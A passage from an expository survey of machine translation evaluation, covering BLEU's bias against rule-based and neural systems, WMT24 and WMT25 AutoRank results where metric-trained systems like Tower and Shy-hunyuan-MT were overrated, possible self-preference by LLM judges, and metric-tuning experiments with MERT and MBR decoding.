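| French–English (10 entries) | Parliament | −0.08 | 9 | 21.4 | 10 |
| | Editorials | +0.19 | 1–8 | 19.4 | 9 |
| German–English (10 entries) | Parliament | −0.05 | 3–9 | 15.9 | 10 |
| | Editorials | +0.30 | 1–4 | 15.6 | 7–9 |
| English–French (7 entries) | Parliament | −0.01 | 2–7 | 25.1 | 7 |
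| | Editorials | +0.50 | 1 | 25.3 | 1 |
| English–German (7 entries) | Parliament | −0.08 | 5–6 | 9.8 | 7 |
| | Editorials | +0.47 | 1 | 10.8 | 1–6 |

On the parliamentary text, Systran had the lowest BLEU score in all four translation directions. In three of them, people rated a statistical system from the University of Valencia far below Systran. For French to English, Valencia's adequacy score was −0.76 and its BLEU score was 24.1.

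On the editorials, Systran's BLEU scores stayed roughly the same while the statistical systems' scores fell, from between 31 and 32 points to between 22 and 24 for English to French. Some of that drop was a real loss of quality, since human judges also moved Systran up. But in English to French, Systran went from last to first on BLEU, and the disagreement with the judges disappeared. Koehn (2007), in *Evaluating Evaluation*, asked whether this solved what he called the "Systran puzzle", with BLEU's literalness as the whole explanation. Results for the other directions suggest that it didn't. For German to English, Systran was among the top four for adequacy but no better than seventh on BLEU, on text that favoured no team.

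The following year's contest, described in *(Meta-) Evaluation of Machine Translation* (Callison-Burch, Fordyce and colleagues, 2007), used editorials again, but this time the organisers gave the teams about a million words of such text per language for training, along with material for tuning. The human rank below is based on how often judges preferred a system's sentence to another system's.

| Editorials, 2007 | Entries | Systran's human rank | Systran's BLEU rank |
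|---|---|---|---|
| German–English | 5 | 1 | 4 |
| English–German | 6 | 1 | 5 |
| Spanish–English | 7 | 3 | 6 |
| English–Spanish | 7 | 1 | 7 |
| French–English | 7 | 4 | 7 |
| English–French | 8 | 1 | 5 |

Human judges still ranked Systran first for English to French, but it had fallen from first to fifth on BLEU. The most likely reason is that its rivals could now train and tune on editorials. The comparison is loose because the test sentences and many of the systems had also changed.

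Across the 2007 contest, Systran's entries took 32% of first places on the human measures but only 2% on eleven automatic metrics. Some of these entries combined rule-based and statistical methods. Systran and Edinburgh jointly entered a system that used statistical post-editing, in which a phrase-based system rewrites the rule-based output. Post-editing should have raised the BLEU scores by adding familiar phrases, so it can't explain why they were low, but it makes the entries a poor sample of rule-based translation. Martindale (2012) questioned whether BLEU was reliable for comparing weak rule-based systems with such hybrids.

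By 2006, contest organisers had begun to depend less on BLEU. NIST (2006) kept it as the official metric for that year's evaluation but also used three other metrics and human assessment. The 2007 workshop treated human judgments as authoritative. For the 2009 workshop, Koehn told participants that human ranking of sentences was the official measure. Rule-based systems took part only for comparison because they used resources beyond the training data supplied.

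### Counting corrections in Basque

Evaluators can avoid relying on a fixed reference by having someone correct each system's output and counting the changes. The human-targeted translation edit rate (HTER) divides the number of words inserted, deleted or replaced, plus the number of word groups moved, by the length of the corrected text. The editor makes as few changes as possible, so acceptable synonyms and differences in word order do not raise the score.

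*Evaluación de un sistema de traducción automática basado en reglas* (Mayor, Alegria and colleagues, 2009) used HTER to compare two Spanish-to-Basque systems. Matxin, which the team had built, was rule-based. Matrex learned from 50,000 translated sentences from a consumer magazine. The team tested both on new sentences from the magazine and on broadcast news.

| Text | System | Words to correct | BLEU × 100 |
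|---|---|---|---|
| News | Matxin (rule-based) | 40.4% | 9.30 |
| | Matrex (corpus-based) | 71.9% | 9.02 |
| Magazine | Matxin (rule-based) | 43.6% | 6.31 |
| | Matrex (corpus-based) | 58.0% | 8.03 |

Matxin needed far less correction than Matrex on both kinds of text. But its BLEU score was lower on the magazine text, which resembled Matrex's training data, and only slightly higher on the news. The 2006 contest showed the same pattern. The news text gave Matrex no such advantage, yet the BLEU scores barely reflected a gap of 31 corrections per hundred words.

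The human evaluation in this study relied on one editor, who corrected only 50 sentences from each source for each system, while the BLEU scores used 1,500 sentences and a single reference. Mayor and colleagues also had a stake in Matxin, though they had also helped adapt Matrex to Basque. A difference of 31 points is probably too large to be explained by one editor's habits. The 14-point difference on the magazine text, where BLEU ranked the systems in the opposite order, is less certain.

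### Raters who resembled BLEU

Signs of the problem had already appeared in 2003, in a study mostly favourable to BLEU. Coughlin's *Correlating Automated and Human Assessments of Machine Translation Quality* compared BLEU with two years of human evaluations at Microsoft. In each of 62 tests, raters scored translations of the same sentences by Microsoft's system and by either an older version of it or a commercial rival. The system with the higher BLEU score was also the one the raters scored higher in 59 of the tests, or 95%.

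But these tests contained few if any statistical competitors, so a bias in favour of phrase-based systems could hardly have affected the result. Microsoft's system combined rules with statistics and didn't rely on matching word sequences, and Coughlin presumed that the commercial systems weren't fundamentally statistical either. However, Coughlin mentioned "very preliminary evidence" that statistical systems received higher BLEU scores than other systems with similar human ratings.

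Participants in a 2002 workshop had noticed a similar difference on a metric related to BLEU and attributed it to a more mundane cause, the way systems handled capital letters. Koehn and Monz could rule this out in 2006 because they converted all output to lower case and split it into words with the same software before computing BLEU. Systran still came last on the parliamentary text.

The human raters in Coughlin's study saw one reference translation, without the source text or any context, and scored each output from 1 to 4. Among English-to-Spanish translations with a perfect average score, 69% were identical to the reference. For Canadian parliamentary debates the figure was 81%, even though such text usually allows many good translations. Coughlin suspected that raters who were working quickly on unfamiliar material looked for wording shared with the reference, which is roughly what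 BLEU measures.

If so, the ratings share part of BLEU's bias and make that bias look smaller than it is. The NIST judges of 2005 also scored adequacy against a reference, which should have favoured output closer to it. Their preference for Linear B's freely edited text is therefore more convincing.

### Two explanations for the low scores

By 2007 the pattern worried the manager of GALE, a translation programme run by the US defence research agency DARPA. Hovy proposed two reasons for it in *Investigating Why BLEU Penalizes Non-Statistical Systems*.

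Phrase-based systems tend to keep the word order of the source text, while rule-based systems rearrange it more freely, for example by turning an active clause into a passive one. The rearranged translation may be correct but still lose matches because its word order differs from the reference.

An invented example shows how large the loss can be. Suppose the German source is *Der Ausschuss billigte den Haushalt am Montag* and the reference is "The committee approved the budget on Monday." *Haushalt* can mean "budget" or "household". One system keeps the German word order but translates *Haushalt* as "household", while another correctly chooses "budget" but uses the passive.

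| Output | 1 word | 2 words | 3 words | 4 words | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The committee approved the household on Monday. | 7/8 | 5/7 | 3/6 | 1/5 | 0.50 |
| The budget was approved by the committee on Monday. | 8/10 | 4/9 | 1/8 | 0/7 | 0 |

The correct translation scores zero because it shares no four-word sequence with the reference. Over a whole test set the score would not be zero, but the correct translation would still contribute fewer matches than the wrong one.

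Hovy's second reason is that rules produce general wording. People who write rules save work by choosing a translation that fits many related inputs. A statistical system learns each variation separately, so it is better at reproducing the specific expression in the reference. The rule-based version may read as well or better. Linear B's "will not attend" lost matches to "would boycott" in a similar way, although a person had chosen those words.

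Hovy presented these as possible reasons and did not test them separately. The 2006 contest gives some indirect evidence. Systran's word-order habits presumably didn't change between the Parliament text and the editorials, but the statistical teams' knowledge of the specific wording did. The gap was much smaller on the editorials, which suggests that wording accounted for much of the gap on the Parliament text. Word order could account for some of what remained. The Basque results fit both explanations, since HTER penalizes neither kind of difference.

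### Neural systems against phrase-based ones

A decade later, neural systems were replacing phrase-based ones, and BLEU again favoured the older method. In *Empirical evaluation of NMT and PBSMT quality for large-scale translation production* (2017), Shterionov, Nagle and colleagues used the commercial platform KantanMT to train one system of each kind for five language pairs, with the same legal, medical or technical texts for both systems in a pair. For each language pair, three translation students who were native speakers of the target language compared the outputs for 200 segments. They saw the English source, with the two translations in random order and no reference translation.

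| From English to | Phrase-based BLEU | Neural BLEU | Preferred phrase-based | Preferred neural | No difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 53.1 | 47.5 | 34% | 53% | 13% |
| Chinese | 45.4 | 39.4 | 24% | 39% | 37% |
| Japanese | 63.3 | 40.6 | 21% | 58% | 21% |
| Italian | 57.0 | 42.0 | 19% | 56% | 24% |
| Spanish | 54.8 | 49.2 | 28% | 62% | 10% |

The students preferred the neural system in all five pairs, although the phrase-based system had the higher BLEU score in each. Their preference was among the clearest for Japanese, where the BLEU gap was largest, at nearly 23 points.

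Shterionov and colleagues also looked at the segments on which all three students agreed. Where the students preferred the neural translation, it had the lower BLEU score 48% of the time, averaged over the language pairs, so BLEU's ranking was little better than chance. Where they preferred the phrase-based translation, it had the lower score only 6% of the time.

One of Shterionov and colleagues' German examples shows how a phrase-based system could gain from its training text. The English sentence says that the ministry responsible for the economy and scientific policy must analyse all dossiers. The reference translation is freer and refers to the *Dienststellen des zuständigen Ministers*, the departments of the competent minister. The phrase-based output contains the same words, although the English doesn't mention departments. The system had probably picked up the expression from similar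 documents. Its translation scored 58%. The neural translation scored 0%, although it was closer to the English and Shterionov and colleagues considered it better.

BLEU didn't always rank neural systems lower. Shterionov and colleagues cite a comparison by Junczys-Dowmunt and colleagues on United Nations documents, in which neural systems had higher BLEU scores in all but three of 30 translation directions. Those systems had trained for at least eight days, whereas KantanMT's commercial schedule allowed no more than four. Longer training may make a neural system good enough to score higher despite BLEU's bias. The 2017 result shows that BLEU could reverse the order of the two methods, but not that it usually did or that it delayed the switch to neural translation.

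### Research that BLEU may have held back

In 2006, Callison-Burch and colleagues raised the possibility that researchers had abandoned good ideas because BLEU undervalued some kinds of improvement. They thought some work that hadn't improved BLEU scores might "deserve a second look" with human evaluation aimed at the specific problem it addressed. Their examples were Carpuat and Wu's work on word-sense disambiguation, which chooses between the meanings of an ambiguous word, and attempts by Charniak and colleagues and by Och and colleagues to add syntax.

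BLEU could miss such improvements. In the invented example, changing "household" to "budget" would raise the score from 0.5 to 1, but if the reference had used "spending plan", the same correction would not have raised the score. BLEU can also penalise legitimate changes of word order, which better syntax may produce. Callison-Burch and colleagues also advised against using BLEU to look for improvements that occur rarely in a test set, and many ambiguous words are rare.

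Still, an idea that doesn't work will also fail to raise BLEU. Callison-Burch and colleagues did not show that people preferred the output of any of these systems, so the suggested harm is plausible but unmeasured. They also considered BLEU suitable for tracking broad, incremental changes to a single system, and some of these experiments may have tested such changes.

There is better evidence that BLEU could hide a weakness in the dominant method. Koehn and Monz concluded from the 2006 contest that statistical systems lagged behind Systran when translating into French and German, which have many more word endings than English. They blamed a research focus on translating into English. On parliamentary text, however, Systran had the lowest BLEU scores in both languages. Mayor and colleagues considered BLEU unsuitable for comparing different kinds of system, but they report that conference reviewers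 kept asking researchers outside the dominant method for BLEU scores, even in papers that made such comparisons.

### Causes that the contests leave tangled

The contests show that BLEU underrated rule-based output several times, in several languages and with more than one kind of human judgment. They give much less evidence about the cause, because the statistical systems differed from Systran in design, training text and often tuning all at once.

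The switch from parliamentary text to editorials in 2006 comes closest to isolating one cause, since the systems stayed the same. But it removed two of the statistical systems' advantages at once, because their teams had neither trained nor tuned them on editorials. In 2007 the organisers supplied material for both training and tuning, and Systran returned to the lower BLEU ranks. The results can't separate the effect of its rivals' vocabulary from the effect of their new weights.

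Shterionov and colleagues trained their phrase-based and neural systems on the same texts. But they tuned only the phrase-based systems with minimum error rate training, so a difference between the two kinds of system could come from tuning or from design. None of these comparisons included an untuned phrase-based version, which would separate the two effects.

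## Translation contests scored with neural metrics and language model judges, 2024 and 2025

The 2024 Conference on Machine Translation (WMT24) attracted 28 teams, and the organisers added output from eight large language models and four online translation services. Human raters couldn't cover that many systems, so the organisers used an automatic ranking, AutoRank, to choose which ones people would rate. It combined two neural metrics, MetricX-23-XL with reference translations and CometKiwi-XL without them. The organisers chose metrics with different base models to limit bias. They rescaled each metric's scores so the best system got 1 and the worst got a score equal to the number of systems, then averaged the two.

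Tower, a 70-billion-parameter system from the translation company Unbabel, came first in AutoRank for all 11 language pairs. Its results in human evaluation were more mixed (Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues, 2024, *Findings of the WMT24 General Machine Translation Shared Task*). The ranks include the human translation, and negative scores are MQM scores.

| Language pair | Tower's human rank | Tower's score | Best score of another system |
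|---|---|---|---|
| English–Ukrainian | 1–2 | 89.8 | 90.5 (Claude 3.5) |
| English–Hindi | 1–4 | 90.5 | 91.3 (TranssionMT) |
| English–Czech | 2 | 91.6 | 91.2 (Claude 3.5) |
| English–Chinese | 2–4 | 89.6 | 89.6 (GPT-4) |
| English–German | 2–9 | −1.9 | −1.6 (GPT-4) |
| Czech–Ukrainian | 3–4 | 92.2 | 93.0 (Claude 3.5) |
| English–Russian | 3–5 | 88.1 | 89.1 (Dubformer) |
| English–Icelandic | 4 | 80.2 | 84.3 (Dubformer) |
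| Japanese–Chinese | 4–8 | −1.9 | −1.4 (Claude 3.5) |
| English–Spanish | 5–9 | 88.9 | 93.4 (Dubformer) |
| English–Japanese | 7 | 89.7 | 91.1 (ONLINE-B) |

The organisers credit Tower with winning eight of the pairs. They count a system as a winner if it is in the top cluster, a group of systems that the ratings couldn't fully separate, excluding human translations. Tower therefore counts as a winner for Japanese even though five other machine systems scored higher. It was clearly a strong system, but AutoRank exaggerated its advantage over the others.

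The organisers attribute Tower's AutoRank of 1.0 to its use of MBR decoding with COMET to choose its output, since AutoRank included a metric from the COMET family. That can't fully explain the score, because Tower also had to be best, or very nearly best, on MetricX. Its translations may have been good enough to earn that, or selecting for COMET may also raise MetricX scores, since developers trained both metrics on ratings from past WMT contests. The contest results aren't enough to tell which explanation is right, although researchers have since used the data to test a statistical correction for metric errors.

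Charles University's CUNI-GA was more overrated than Tower. For English to Czech, it had the fourth-best AutoRank of the 16 systems that people rated, but human raters put it 13th.

### How AutoRank worked in 2025

For WMT25 the organisers widened the mix to five metrics of three kinds:

- two language model judges, GPT-4.1 and Command A, with the GEMBA-ESA prompt
- two neural metrics that use references, MetricX-24-Hybrid-XL and XCOMET-XL
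- one quality estimation metric, CometKiwi-XL

The WMT25 organisers expected different kinds of metrics to fail in different ways. Metrics that use references usually agree better with human ratings if the references are good, but metrics without references are safer when a reference is poor. The organisers also hoped that language model judges would be less biased towards systems that use neural metrics to choose their output. However, *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* acknowledges that some teams had already used GEMBA-ESA, one of these judges, as a reward in training.

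*Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* gives the calculation for each language pair:

1. Score every paragraph of every system's output with each metric, and average the scores to get one score x per system and metric.
2. Rescale each metric's scores with z = (x − median) / (best − 25th percentile), where the median, best and percentile are taken over all the systems.
3. Average each system's z values across the metrics, with equal weights.
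4. Convert the averages to a scale on which the best system gets 1 and the worst gets N, the number of systems.

The second step keeps one very bad entry from squeezing the scores of all the good systems into a narrow range. In an ordinary rescaling from worst to best, that entry would set the bottom of the scale.

The organisers made two exceptions. Where no reference translation existed, they dropped CometKiwi and ran MetricX and XCOMET without references. For Bhojpuri and Maasai, where nobody had shown that the neural metrics work, they used only chrF++, an older metric that counts the short sequences of characters and words that the output shares with a reference.

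### Shy-hunyuan-MT's two sets of results

Tencent's Shy-hunyuan-MT came first in AutoRank for 30 of 31 language pairs, all except English to Bhojpuri. The Decoder's *Tencent open sources two high-performing translation models* reported that ranking as Tencent's result at the contest. Human raters scored 16 of the pairs and gave Shy-hunyuan-MT the highest score of any machine system in only one, English to Korean. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was in the top cluster of the human evaluation in 14 of the 16.

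| From English to | Shy-hunyuan-MT's human rank | Its score | Best machine score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korean (MQM) | 1–3 | −2.5 | −2.5 (itself) |
| Russian | 2 | 80.2 | 83.4 (Gemini) |
| Chinese | 2–4 | 88.2 | 88.4 (Algharb) |
| Icelandic | 5 | 63.2 | 77.6 (Gemini) |
| Japanese | 8–12 | 79.9 | 85.8 (Gemini) |
| Egyptian Arabic | 11–16 | 3.2 | 77.0 (GPT-4.1) |

Shy-hunyuan-MT still did well for a model with only seven billion parameters. Kocmi and colleagues report that it won 10 language pairs in the contest's "constrained" category, which is for open models of up to 20 billion parameters. The separate re-annotation of 40 English-to-Serbian documents also supports its quality. The annotator marked errors in 7.0% of its words, compared with 5.8% for Gemini and 8.3% for GPT-4.1. But the automatic metrics overstated its lead, and in some languages they wrongly put it ahead.

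### Where the automatic lead came from

The organisers' tentative explanation is the overlap between Shy-hunyuan-MT's training rewards and AutoRank's XCOMET and GEMBA scores. Zheng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Shy-hunyuan-MT at WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task*, describe the reward for each translation:

r = 0.2 × BLEU + 0.4 × XCOMET + 0.4 × DeepSeek-V3's score

Their training method has the model write a group of translations of the same text. It then compares each reward with the rest of the group:

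advantage = (r − group mean) / group standard deviation

Training makes translations with a positive advantage more likely. With rewards of 0.70, 0.74, 0.78 and 0.82, the advantages are about −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. If the rewards were ten times closer together, the advantages would be the same. So when a model's translations are all about equally good, a slight quirk in XCOMET's scoring can influence training as much as a real difference in quality does when the translations vary more. A separate penalty limits how far the model drifts from its starting point.

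The reward also shaped the final output through a second model. The system generated five candidate translations of each text, and this second model, trained with the same reward, either picked one or wrote a new translation based on all five. The conclusion of the WMT25 findings gives "persistent metric bias in MBR" as the cause, but Zheng and colleagues don't describe any MBR decoding, so training against the metrics is a more likely explanation.

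The published scores give some idea of which metrics were responsible. For English to Italian, which had no reference translation and therefore only four metrics, the AutoRank formula gives these values:

| Metric | Shy-hunyuan-MT | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Shy-hunyuan-MT, rescaled | Gemini, rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 as judge | 88.7 | 90.5 | 0.61 | 0.72 |
| Command A as judge | 84.6 | 85.5 | 0.68 | 0.73 |
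| MetricX | −4.7 | −5.6 | 0.67 | 0.24 |
| XCOMET | 0.620 | 0.537 | 0.71 | 0.08 |
| Average | | | 0.67 | 0.44 |

Both language model judges scored Gemini slightly higher, but both neural metrics scored Shy-hunyuan-MT higher by much larger margins, the largest on XCOMET. The metrics had equal weights, so these larger margins determined the order, and Shy-hunyuan-MT received an AutoRank of 1.0 to Gemini's 4.4. Human raters gave Shy-hunyuan-MT 78.7 and Gemini 79.4, too close to separate them.

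The results were similar for eight other target languages (Egyptian Arabic, Czech, Estonian, Icelandic, Japanese, Korean, Russian and Serbian). Counting Italian, the GPT-4.1 judge scored Gemini above Shy-hunyuan-MT in all nine languages, and human raters did in all but Korean. MetricX put Shy-hunyuan-MT first or tied for first in all nine. Command A scored Shy-hunyuan-MT above Gemini only in Estonian, Icelandic and Serbian, the three of these languages that Command A does not support.

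This supports the part of the organisers' explanation about XCOMET better than the part about GEMBA. However, the DeepSeek reward may have raised the judges' scores, which were remarkably high for such a small model. The overlap also doesn't directly explain the lead on MetricX, which wasn't part of the reward. As with Tower, the training may have exploited weaknesses that XCOMET and MetricX share.

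The wider mix of metrics helped in at least one case. Laniqo, which used MBR decoding and quality estimation, had the highest XCOMET score for Italian but the lowest human score of the 18 systems that raters assessed. Both language model judges also scored it well below the leaders, which lowered it to tenth of those 18 in AutoRank.

### Maasai, Egyptian Arabic and MBR systems that did well

AutoRank used only chrF++ for Maasai, without XCOMET or a judge, and Shy-hunyuan-MT still ranked first. Its reward included BLEU, which also counts matches with a reference, and this might have helped. But chrF++ ranked it only 21st in Bhojpuri, where human raters put it last of 19 entries. The chrF++ score of 40.6 that Zheng and colleagues list for Bhojpuri is probably a copying error, since the organisers' table gives 28.8 for their system and 40.6 for Gemini. The team had listed Bhojpuri as a supported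 language and Maasai as unsupported, the reverse of what these results would suggest.

The Maasai ranking probably means very little. The best system averaged only 9.8 points out of 100, the human translation 9.6, and Shy-hunyuan-MT 4.8. The correlation between annotators was 0.17. With output this poor, a lead of 1.6 points on chrF++ is almost no help in judging which translation a reader could use.

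Metrics and human raters disagreed much more on Egyptian Arabic, but the dialect may explain it. Many systems wrote Modern Standard Arabic instead, and nine of the 18 machine systems got human scores below 4. One of the nine was AyaExpanse-8B, a general model that the organisers prompted, so a system could fail without being tuned to a metric. But the neural metrics seem to have favoured Modern Standard Arabic. XCOMET gave Shy-hunyuan-MT 0.388 and GPT-4.1 0.265, while human raters gave them 3.2 and 77.0.

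The GPT-4.1 judge did better here. The five systems it scored highest were the same five that people rated highest, though in a different order. But it gave Shy-hunyuan-MT 75.0, only nine points less than it gave GPT-4.1, so it greatly underestimated how badly the translation had failed.

MBR decoding doesn't reliably lead AutoRank to overrate a system. Wenyiil used MBR decoding with quality estimation, and human raters often ranked it at least as high as AutoRank did. For English to Russian, it was sixth in AutoRank among the machine systems that people rated, and third on human scores. It also shared the top three human ranks for Ukrainian. Algharb, another MBR system, was fourth in AutoRank for Chinese and first in the human ranking. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Marco Large Translation Model at WMT2025*, say that Algharb combines MBR decoding with word alignment, which matches words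 in the translation to words in the source. The alignment might catch omissions that a metric alone would miss.

In2x also used MBR decoding, and its Japanese translations fell from second place to twelfth. The three systems differ in their base models, training and decoding, so the contest can't show why their results with MBR decoding differed so much.

### Judges that were also contestants

GPT-4.1 and Command A helped rank their own translations. Kocmi and colleagues don't analyse whether this benefited the two models, but their tables allow a rough check. The rankings below exclude human translations and systems that people didn't rate.

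AutoRank used the language model judges in 14 of the language pairs with human ratings. GPT-4.1 ranked higher in the human ratings than in AutoRank in eight of these pairs, lower in four and the same in two. Many of the rises were by one place, because Shy-hunyuan-MT dropped below it. The largest rise was from tenth to first, in Egyptian Arabic. GPT-4.1 fell in Chinese, Czech, Japanese and Ukrainian, where it went from a tie for third to sixth.

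People rated Command A in seven of these pairs. In Egyptian Arabic, it rose from 15th under AutoRank to second in the human ranking, and people also ranked it higher than AutoRank did in Italian and Czech. It fell by one or two places in the two pairs with Ukrainian as the target, and its rank hardly changed in the other two. AutoRank does not appear to have consistently overrated either model.

Each judge had only a small share in AutoRank, though, so a preference for its own translations could be hard to see in the final rankings and easier to see in the judges' separate scores. In all nine target languages above, GPT-4.1 scored Gemini's translations higher than its own. In eight of the nine, it put the gap between them wider than Command A did when scoring the same two systems. For Serbian, GPT-4.1 scored its own translations 3.8 points below Gemini's, while Command A scored them only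 0.2 points below.

Command A's scores for its own translations show one possible sign of self-preference, in Estonian, but its weak Estonian is a more likely explanation. It scored its Estonian translations 63.9, while GPT-4.1 scored them 48.4. The gap was almost as large for TowerPlus-72B, an unrelated system with poor Estonian output, which Command A scored 54.7 and GPT-4.1 scored 40.3. In Egyptian Arabic, which Command A handles well, it ranked its own translations eighth, while GPT-4.1 had them tied for third.

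This makes large effects in this contest less likely, but it is only weak evidence against smaller ones. The two judges use the scale differently, and a judge could score its own translations below Gemini's and still score them too highly. With enough human ratings of the same outputs, the regression that Spiliopoulou and colleagues used could better separate these possibilities.

### One model with and without tuning

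WMT25 accidentally included something close to a before-and-after comparison. The organisers prompted the ordinary Command A model for translations, and another entry, CommandA-WMT, used the same 111-billion-parameter model with preference tuning, MBR decoding and a reasoning step added. Lower AutoRank scores and higher human scores are better.

| Language pair | AutoRank, ordinary | AutoRank, tuned | Human score, ordinary | Human score, tuned |
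|---|---|---|---|---|
| English–Czech | 8.8 | 3.6 | 76.4 | 82.6 |
| Czech–Ukrainian | 4.6 | 1.3 | 86.4 | 88.7 |
| English–Ukrainian | 7.4 | 3.9 | 84.0 | 86.3 |
| English–Italian | 8.4 | 2.6 | 73.2 | 75.5 |
| English–Korean (MQM) | 6.0 | 2.9 | −4.7 | −4.3 |
| Czech–German | 4.8 | 2.1 | 86.8 | 85.6 |
| English–Egyptian Arabic | 8.6 | 4.1 | 74.0 | 34.6 |

The tuned model scored better than the ordinary model on AutoRank in all seven language pairs. Human scores improved in five, although the gains in Italian and Korean were too small to distinguish the two versions. The tuning therefore often made the translations better, and the AutoRank gains were not purely metric interference. But human raters preferred the ordinary model for Czech to German, and the tuned model was much worse for Egyptian Arabic, perhaps because the tuning pushed it towards standard Arabic.

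Both versions use the same base model, but the training data, preference tuning and output selection method all changed at once. Kovacs and colleagues isolated the effect of MBR decoding.

A contest can still show that a ranking is wrong for particular systems and texts, which is all someone choosing a translation system needs to know. It can do this only for systems that people rated. WMT25 used AutoRank to choose about 18 systems per language pair for human rating, giving priority to the best eight constrained ones. A good system that AutoRank badly underrated would therefore have kept its low rank as its official result. In Maasai, GPT-4.1 was near the bottom on chrF++, so its translations were not rated by people.

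WMT25 had no human evaluation for another 15 language pairs, including some with widely used languages such as German, Hindi and Turkish. The only result for each of these pairs is Shy-hunyuan-MT's first place in AutoRank. Human ratings for other pairs suggest that some of these first places are wrong, but they don't identify which ones.

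## Experiments that tune one translation system to different metrics

Contest entries differ in more than the metric they were optimised against, so their results don't show the effect of that optimisation alone. To isolate it, researchers optimise several versions of a single translation system, each against a different metric. They then score every version with every metric and, in the best studies, also ask people to rate the versions.

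The scores form a grid, with a row for each tuning metric and a column for each scoring metric. The version tuned to a metric usually scores best on that metric. This gain is a sign of bias only if human raters don't confirm it, because tuning to a good metric should also improve the translations.

### Minimum error rate training

Early experiments used phrase-based systems, which output the translation with the highest weighted sum of feature scores. Och (2003), in *Minimum Error Rate Training in Statistical Machine Translation*, gave developers what became the standard method of fitting those weights to a metric. The difficulty is that most small changes to a weight have no effect, because the same translation stays on top. Then, at some point, another translation overtakes it and the metric score jumps. Methods that follow a slope can't work on such a surface, so the training software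 does the following:

1. Translate the tuning set with the current weights and keep a list of the best candidates for each sentence.
2. Choose a direction in which to change the weights, for example by varying one and holding the rest fixed. Each candidate's total score then changes along a straight line.
3. Find the points where one candidate's line crosses above the others and a new translation becomes the output.
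4. Compute the metric once for each interval between those points, since the output is constant within an interval, and move the weights to the best one.
5. Repeat in other directions, then translate the tuning set again with the new weights, until the score stops improving.

Suppose a sentence has three candidate translations with total scores of 4, 3 + w and 2w, where w is the weight being varied. The system outputs the first when w is below 1, the second when w is between 1 and 3, and the third when w is above 3. If the metric scores of the three candidates are 0.3, 0.5 and 0.4, any w between 1 and 3 yields the highest metric score, 0.5. For a whole tuning set, the software pools the values of w at which each sentence's output changes.

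Macherey, Och and colleagues (2008) explain in *Lattice-based Minimum Error Rate Training for Statistical Machine Translation* that the search along each line is exact for the candidates on the list. The final weights still depend on where the search starts, so developers run it from many random starting points.

### One phrase-based system and many metrics

The same procedure works with any metric that is fast enough to compute. *The Best Lexical Metric for Phrase-Based Statistical MT System Optimization* (Cer, Manning and Jurafsky, 2010) quotes Och's expectation that "improved evaluation measures lead directly to improved machine translation quality". By 2010 several metrics agreed with human judgments better than BLEU did, so on that expectation, systems tuned to them should have produced better translations.

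Two of these metrics were TER and METEOR. TER counts the insertions, deletions, replacements and moves needed per hundred reference words to turn the output into the reference, so a lower score is better. METEOR matches individual words, including synonyms and words with the same stem. Its standard settings penalise missing words more than extra ones.

Cer and colleagues took a Chinese-to-English system with 14 weights and an Arabic-to-English system with 16, and tuned each one separately to more than a dozen metrics or metric variants. The table shows results for three versions of the Chinese-to-English system, with BLEU and METEOR scores multiplied by 100.

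| Tuned to | BLEU | TER | METEOR |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 31.8 | 76.8 | 43.3 |
| TER | 28.8 | 71.3 | 38.7 |
| METEOR | 30.0 | 84.7 | 44.7 |

Each version of the system tended to score best on the family of metrics it was tuned to, but not always on the exact metric. For example, a version tuned to a BLEU variant that counts sequences of up to three words scored 32.5 on ordinary BLEU, higher than the version tuned to ordinary BLEU. The metrics that count edits were nearly interchangeable as tuning targets.

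Human preferences were much weaker. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, compared pairs of versions on 200 sentences per source language, with one reference translation in view. Only three of the 25 comparisons reached statistical significance:

- For Chinese, they preferred the BLEU version to one tuned to TERp, an extension of TER that accepts synonyms and paraphrases, 57.5% of the time.
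- For Chinese, they preferred a version tuned to a variant of METEOR to the TERp version 60% of the time.
- For Arabic, they preferred the BLEU version to the version tuned to that METEOR variant 62% of the time.

Only the Arabic result would survive a strict correction for the number of comparisons.

Large differences in metric scores therefore often meant little or no difference for readers. The METEOR version needed about eight more edits per hundred words than the BLEU version, yet the workers chose it slightly more often (52.5%, a difference that could easily be due to chance). Its TER score was probably poor because METEOR's standard settings encourage longer translations. When Cer and colleagues changed the settings to penalise missing and superfluous words equally, tuning to METEOR gave a TER score of 74.9 instead of 84.7.

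The results gave little support to Och's expectation. TERp had agreed with human judgments better than BLEU in earlier evaluations, but people liked the translations tuned to TERp less than those tuned to BLEU for Chinese, and about equally for Arabic. Tuning to a variant of TERp with edit costs fitted to human judgments did no better than tuning to TERp itself. Cer and colleagues suggest that phrase-based systems lacked the features to benefit from TER's more lenient treatment of word order. They also point out that tuning can exploit gaps in a metric. For example, tuning to BLEU without its brevity penalty would probably produce absurdly short translations. That metric might still rank ordinary systems well, because they don't produce such output.

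The experiment also helps show how much of BLEU's bias toward phrase-based systems came from tuning, which the contests left open. Tuning to BLEU instead of TER raised the BLEU score by 3.0 points for Chinese and 0.5 for Arabic. In the comparison by Shterionov and colleagues, phrase-based systems led neural ones by 5.6 to 22.7 BLEU points, although readers preferred the neural output. Tuning alone probably doesn't explain leads of that size. This estimate is rough because the two studies used different languages and reference translations, and an untuned system might have scored even lower than the one tuned to TER.

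### Neural metrics as the chooser

MBR decoding, which uses a metric to choose among a system's own candidate translations, makes the experiment cleaner because the system's weights never change and every metric is used on the same candidates.

In *High Quality Rather than High Model Probability*, Freitag, Grangier and colleagues (2021) were the first to use neural metrics to choose among a system's draft translations. They built a neural translation system and sampled 1,000 drafts per sentence. The baseline was beam search, which extends the few most probable partial translations at each step and outputs a translation with close to the highest overall probability. Professional translators marked errors under MQM, where a lower penalty is better. YiSi, one of the metrics in the English-to-German results below, compares words by their representations in a pretrained network and is not trained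 on human ratings.

| Output | BLEU | YiSi | BLEURT | Human penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam search | 34.3 | 85.3 | 71.6 | 2.03 |
| Chosen by BLEU | 34.7 | 85.4 | 70.5 | 1.86 |
| Chosen by YiSi | 34.2 | 86.0 | 71.6 | 2.45 |
| Chosen by BLEURT | 25.4 | 83.1 | 79.0 | 1.66 |
| Human translation | 31.5 | 84.7 | 75.6 | 0.39 |

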